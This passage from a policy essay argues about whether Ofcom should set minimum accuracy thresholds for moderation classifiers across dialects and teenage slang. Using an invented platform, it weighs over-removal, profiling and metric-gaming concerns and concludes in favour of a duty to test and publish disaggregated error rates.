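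The main argument for such a group-level duty is that averages hide harm. Senator Luján and Representative Cárdenas came close to proposing one in the LISTOS Act, which would require platforms to enforce their rules consistently across languages. Demands in the UK have been more general. According to Ofcom's summary of consultation responses, 5Rights wanted the regulator to recommend the outcomes that performance targets should achieve, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, wanted common metrics so that people could compare companies. Both warned that companies might choose metrics that made them look good, and a 99% target that a switched-off classifier would meet supports their concern. But neither demand would help speakers of a dialect unless somebody also broke the figures down by dialect, since the invented platform would pass a 75% threshold for all bullying.

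Smith's criticism of Ofcom gives supporters of a fixed rule another argument, which is that even a disproportionate fixed rule would be clear enough to count as law. Ofcom has acknowledged that leaving the balance to providers could make the effect on users' expression vary significantly between services. Smith would probably not side with these supporters, though, because he also thinks that a small number of false positives can interfere disproportionately with free expression.

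The strongest objection to a minimum catch rate is that it encourages over-removal. Big Brother Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two civil liberties groups, told Ofcom that speed targets would lead companies to delete too much. Open Rights Group's *Response to Ofcom consultation Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) complains that companies get no meaningful guidance on balancing accuracy with speed, while the penalties favour speed. These groups were not discussing dialects, but a minimum catch rate creates the same incentive. Suppose the platform reaches an 80% catch rate in Moroccan Arabic just by lowering its threshold, and wrongful flags rise from 0.5% to 3% of harmless posts. Each month it then catches 1,200 more bullying posts and flags 9,900 more harmless ones, or about eight harmless posts for each extra bullying post caught.

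Supporters can reply that the law should also cap false positives. That would stop the platform from meeting the duty by removing harmless posts. But a new dialect classifier might then fail both limits for years, and a company might find it safer to discourage the dialect than to moderate it. Companies might also reject valid appeals to improve their accuracy figures, as Pinterest told Ofcom. A regulator could prevent this by having independent speakers of the dialect relabel a sample of posts.

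Another objection is that platforms would have to profile speakers. Testing mostly doesn't require this, because it needs only a sample of posts with the names removed. The objection is stronger against a fixed threshold. A platform that must reach 80% in every dialect may decide to identify the dialect of every post and treat each one differently, which comes close to keeping a record of who speaks what. Google raised a related point in an Ofcom consultation on accrediting detection tools, saying that figures specific to UK users could be hard to produce. Ofcom agreed to accept results from users elsewhere. That works quite well for Moroccan Arabic, since most of its speakers live outside the UK, but poorly for the slang of British teenagers.

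Critics also argue that a number would soon be out of date. Ofcom gave similar reasons in 2024 for refusing to set a baseline: it lacked the evidence, services differed too much, and companies needed to adjust their targets as circumstances changed. The lack of evidence is becoming a weaker reason, because Ofcom can now demand figures from the largest platforms. According to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, the first UK transparency reports are due in 2027. The argument about change remains strong, above all for slang. An 80% threshold could be too strict for an expression that is a week old and too lenient for standard English. The invented classifier already reaches 80% on standard English, so the company would have no legal reason to improve it.

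A fixed test set would make results easier to compare but also easier to manipulate. Ofcom decided against prescribing one for accreditation, partly because it could not easily tell whether a developer had tested honestly or had processed the data to improve the result.

FIPR (2026), a British technology policy think tank, doubts the whole approach, objecting that current policy gives technology providers considerable power over solutions and does little about the business models that cause much of the harm. On that view, a platform might prevent more bullying if it stopped recommending strangers' posts to teenagers than if it raised its classifiers' catch rate by ten percentage points, but a threshold for classifiers would not count the change to recommendations.

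A duty to test and publish the results, without a fixed threshold, avoids most of these problems. Each year, a large platform would test its deployed system on recent posts in the main languages and dialects of its users, and on teenagers' posts. It would publish both error rates for each group with the sample sizes, and explain any gap larger than a tolerance it had set in advance. The duty would need fixed definitions, or the figures would be as hard to compare as those in the EU's reports.

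Fairness is already one of the four principles in Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA*, alongside technical performance, robustness and maintainability, but nothing links it to ordinary moderation. 5Rights Foundation objects that Ofcom does not always require even the largest and riskiest companies to include product test results in their risk assessments. Requiring those results, broken down by group, would be a small change to the rules. Under that requirement, managers in the invented case would have had to include the engineers' 50% in the assessment or break a clear rule.

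Supporters of thresholds can fairly object that a company might publish a terrible figure every year and face no penalty. The existing process duties partly address this, because publishing a gap proves that the company knows about it, which makes inaction much harder to defend. Ofcom could go further and deny the safe harbour to a provider that reports the same large gap two years running without a good reason, though that would probably require a change to the Act. In the US, even the duty to publish might violate the First Amendment.
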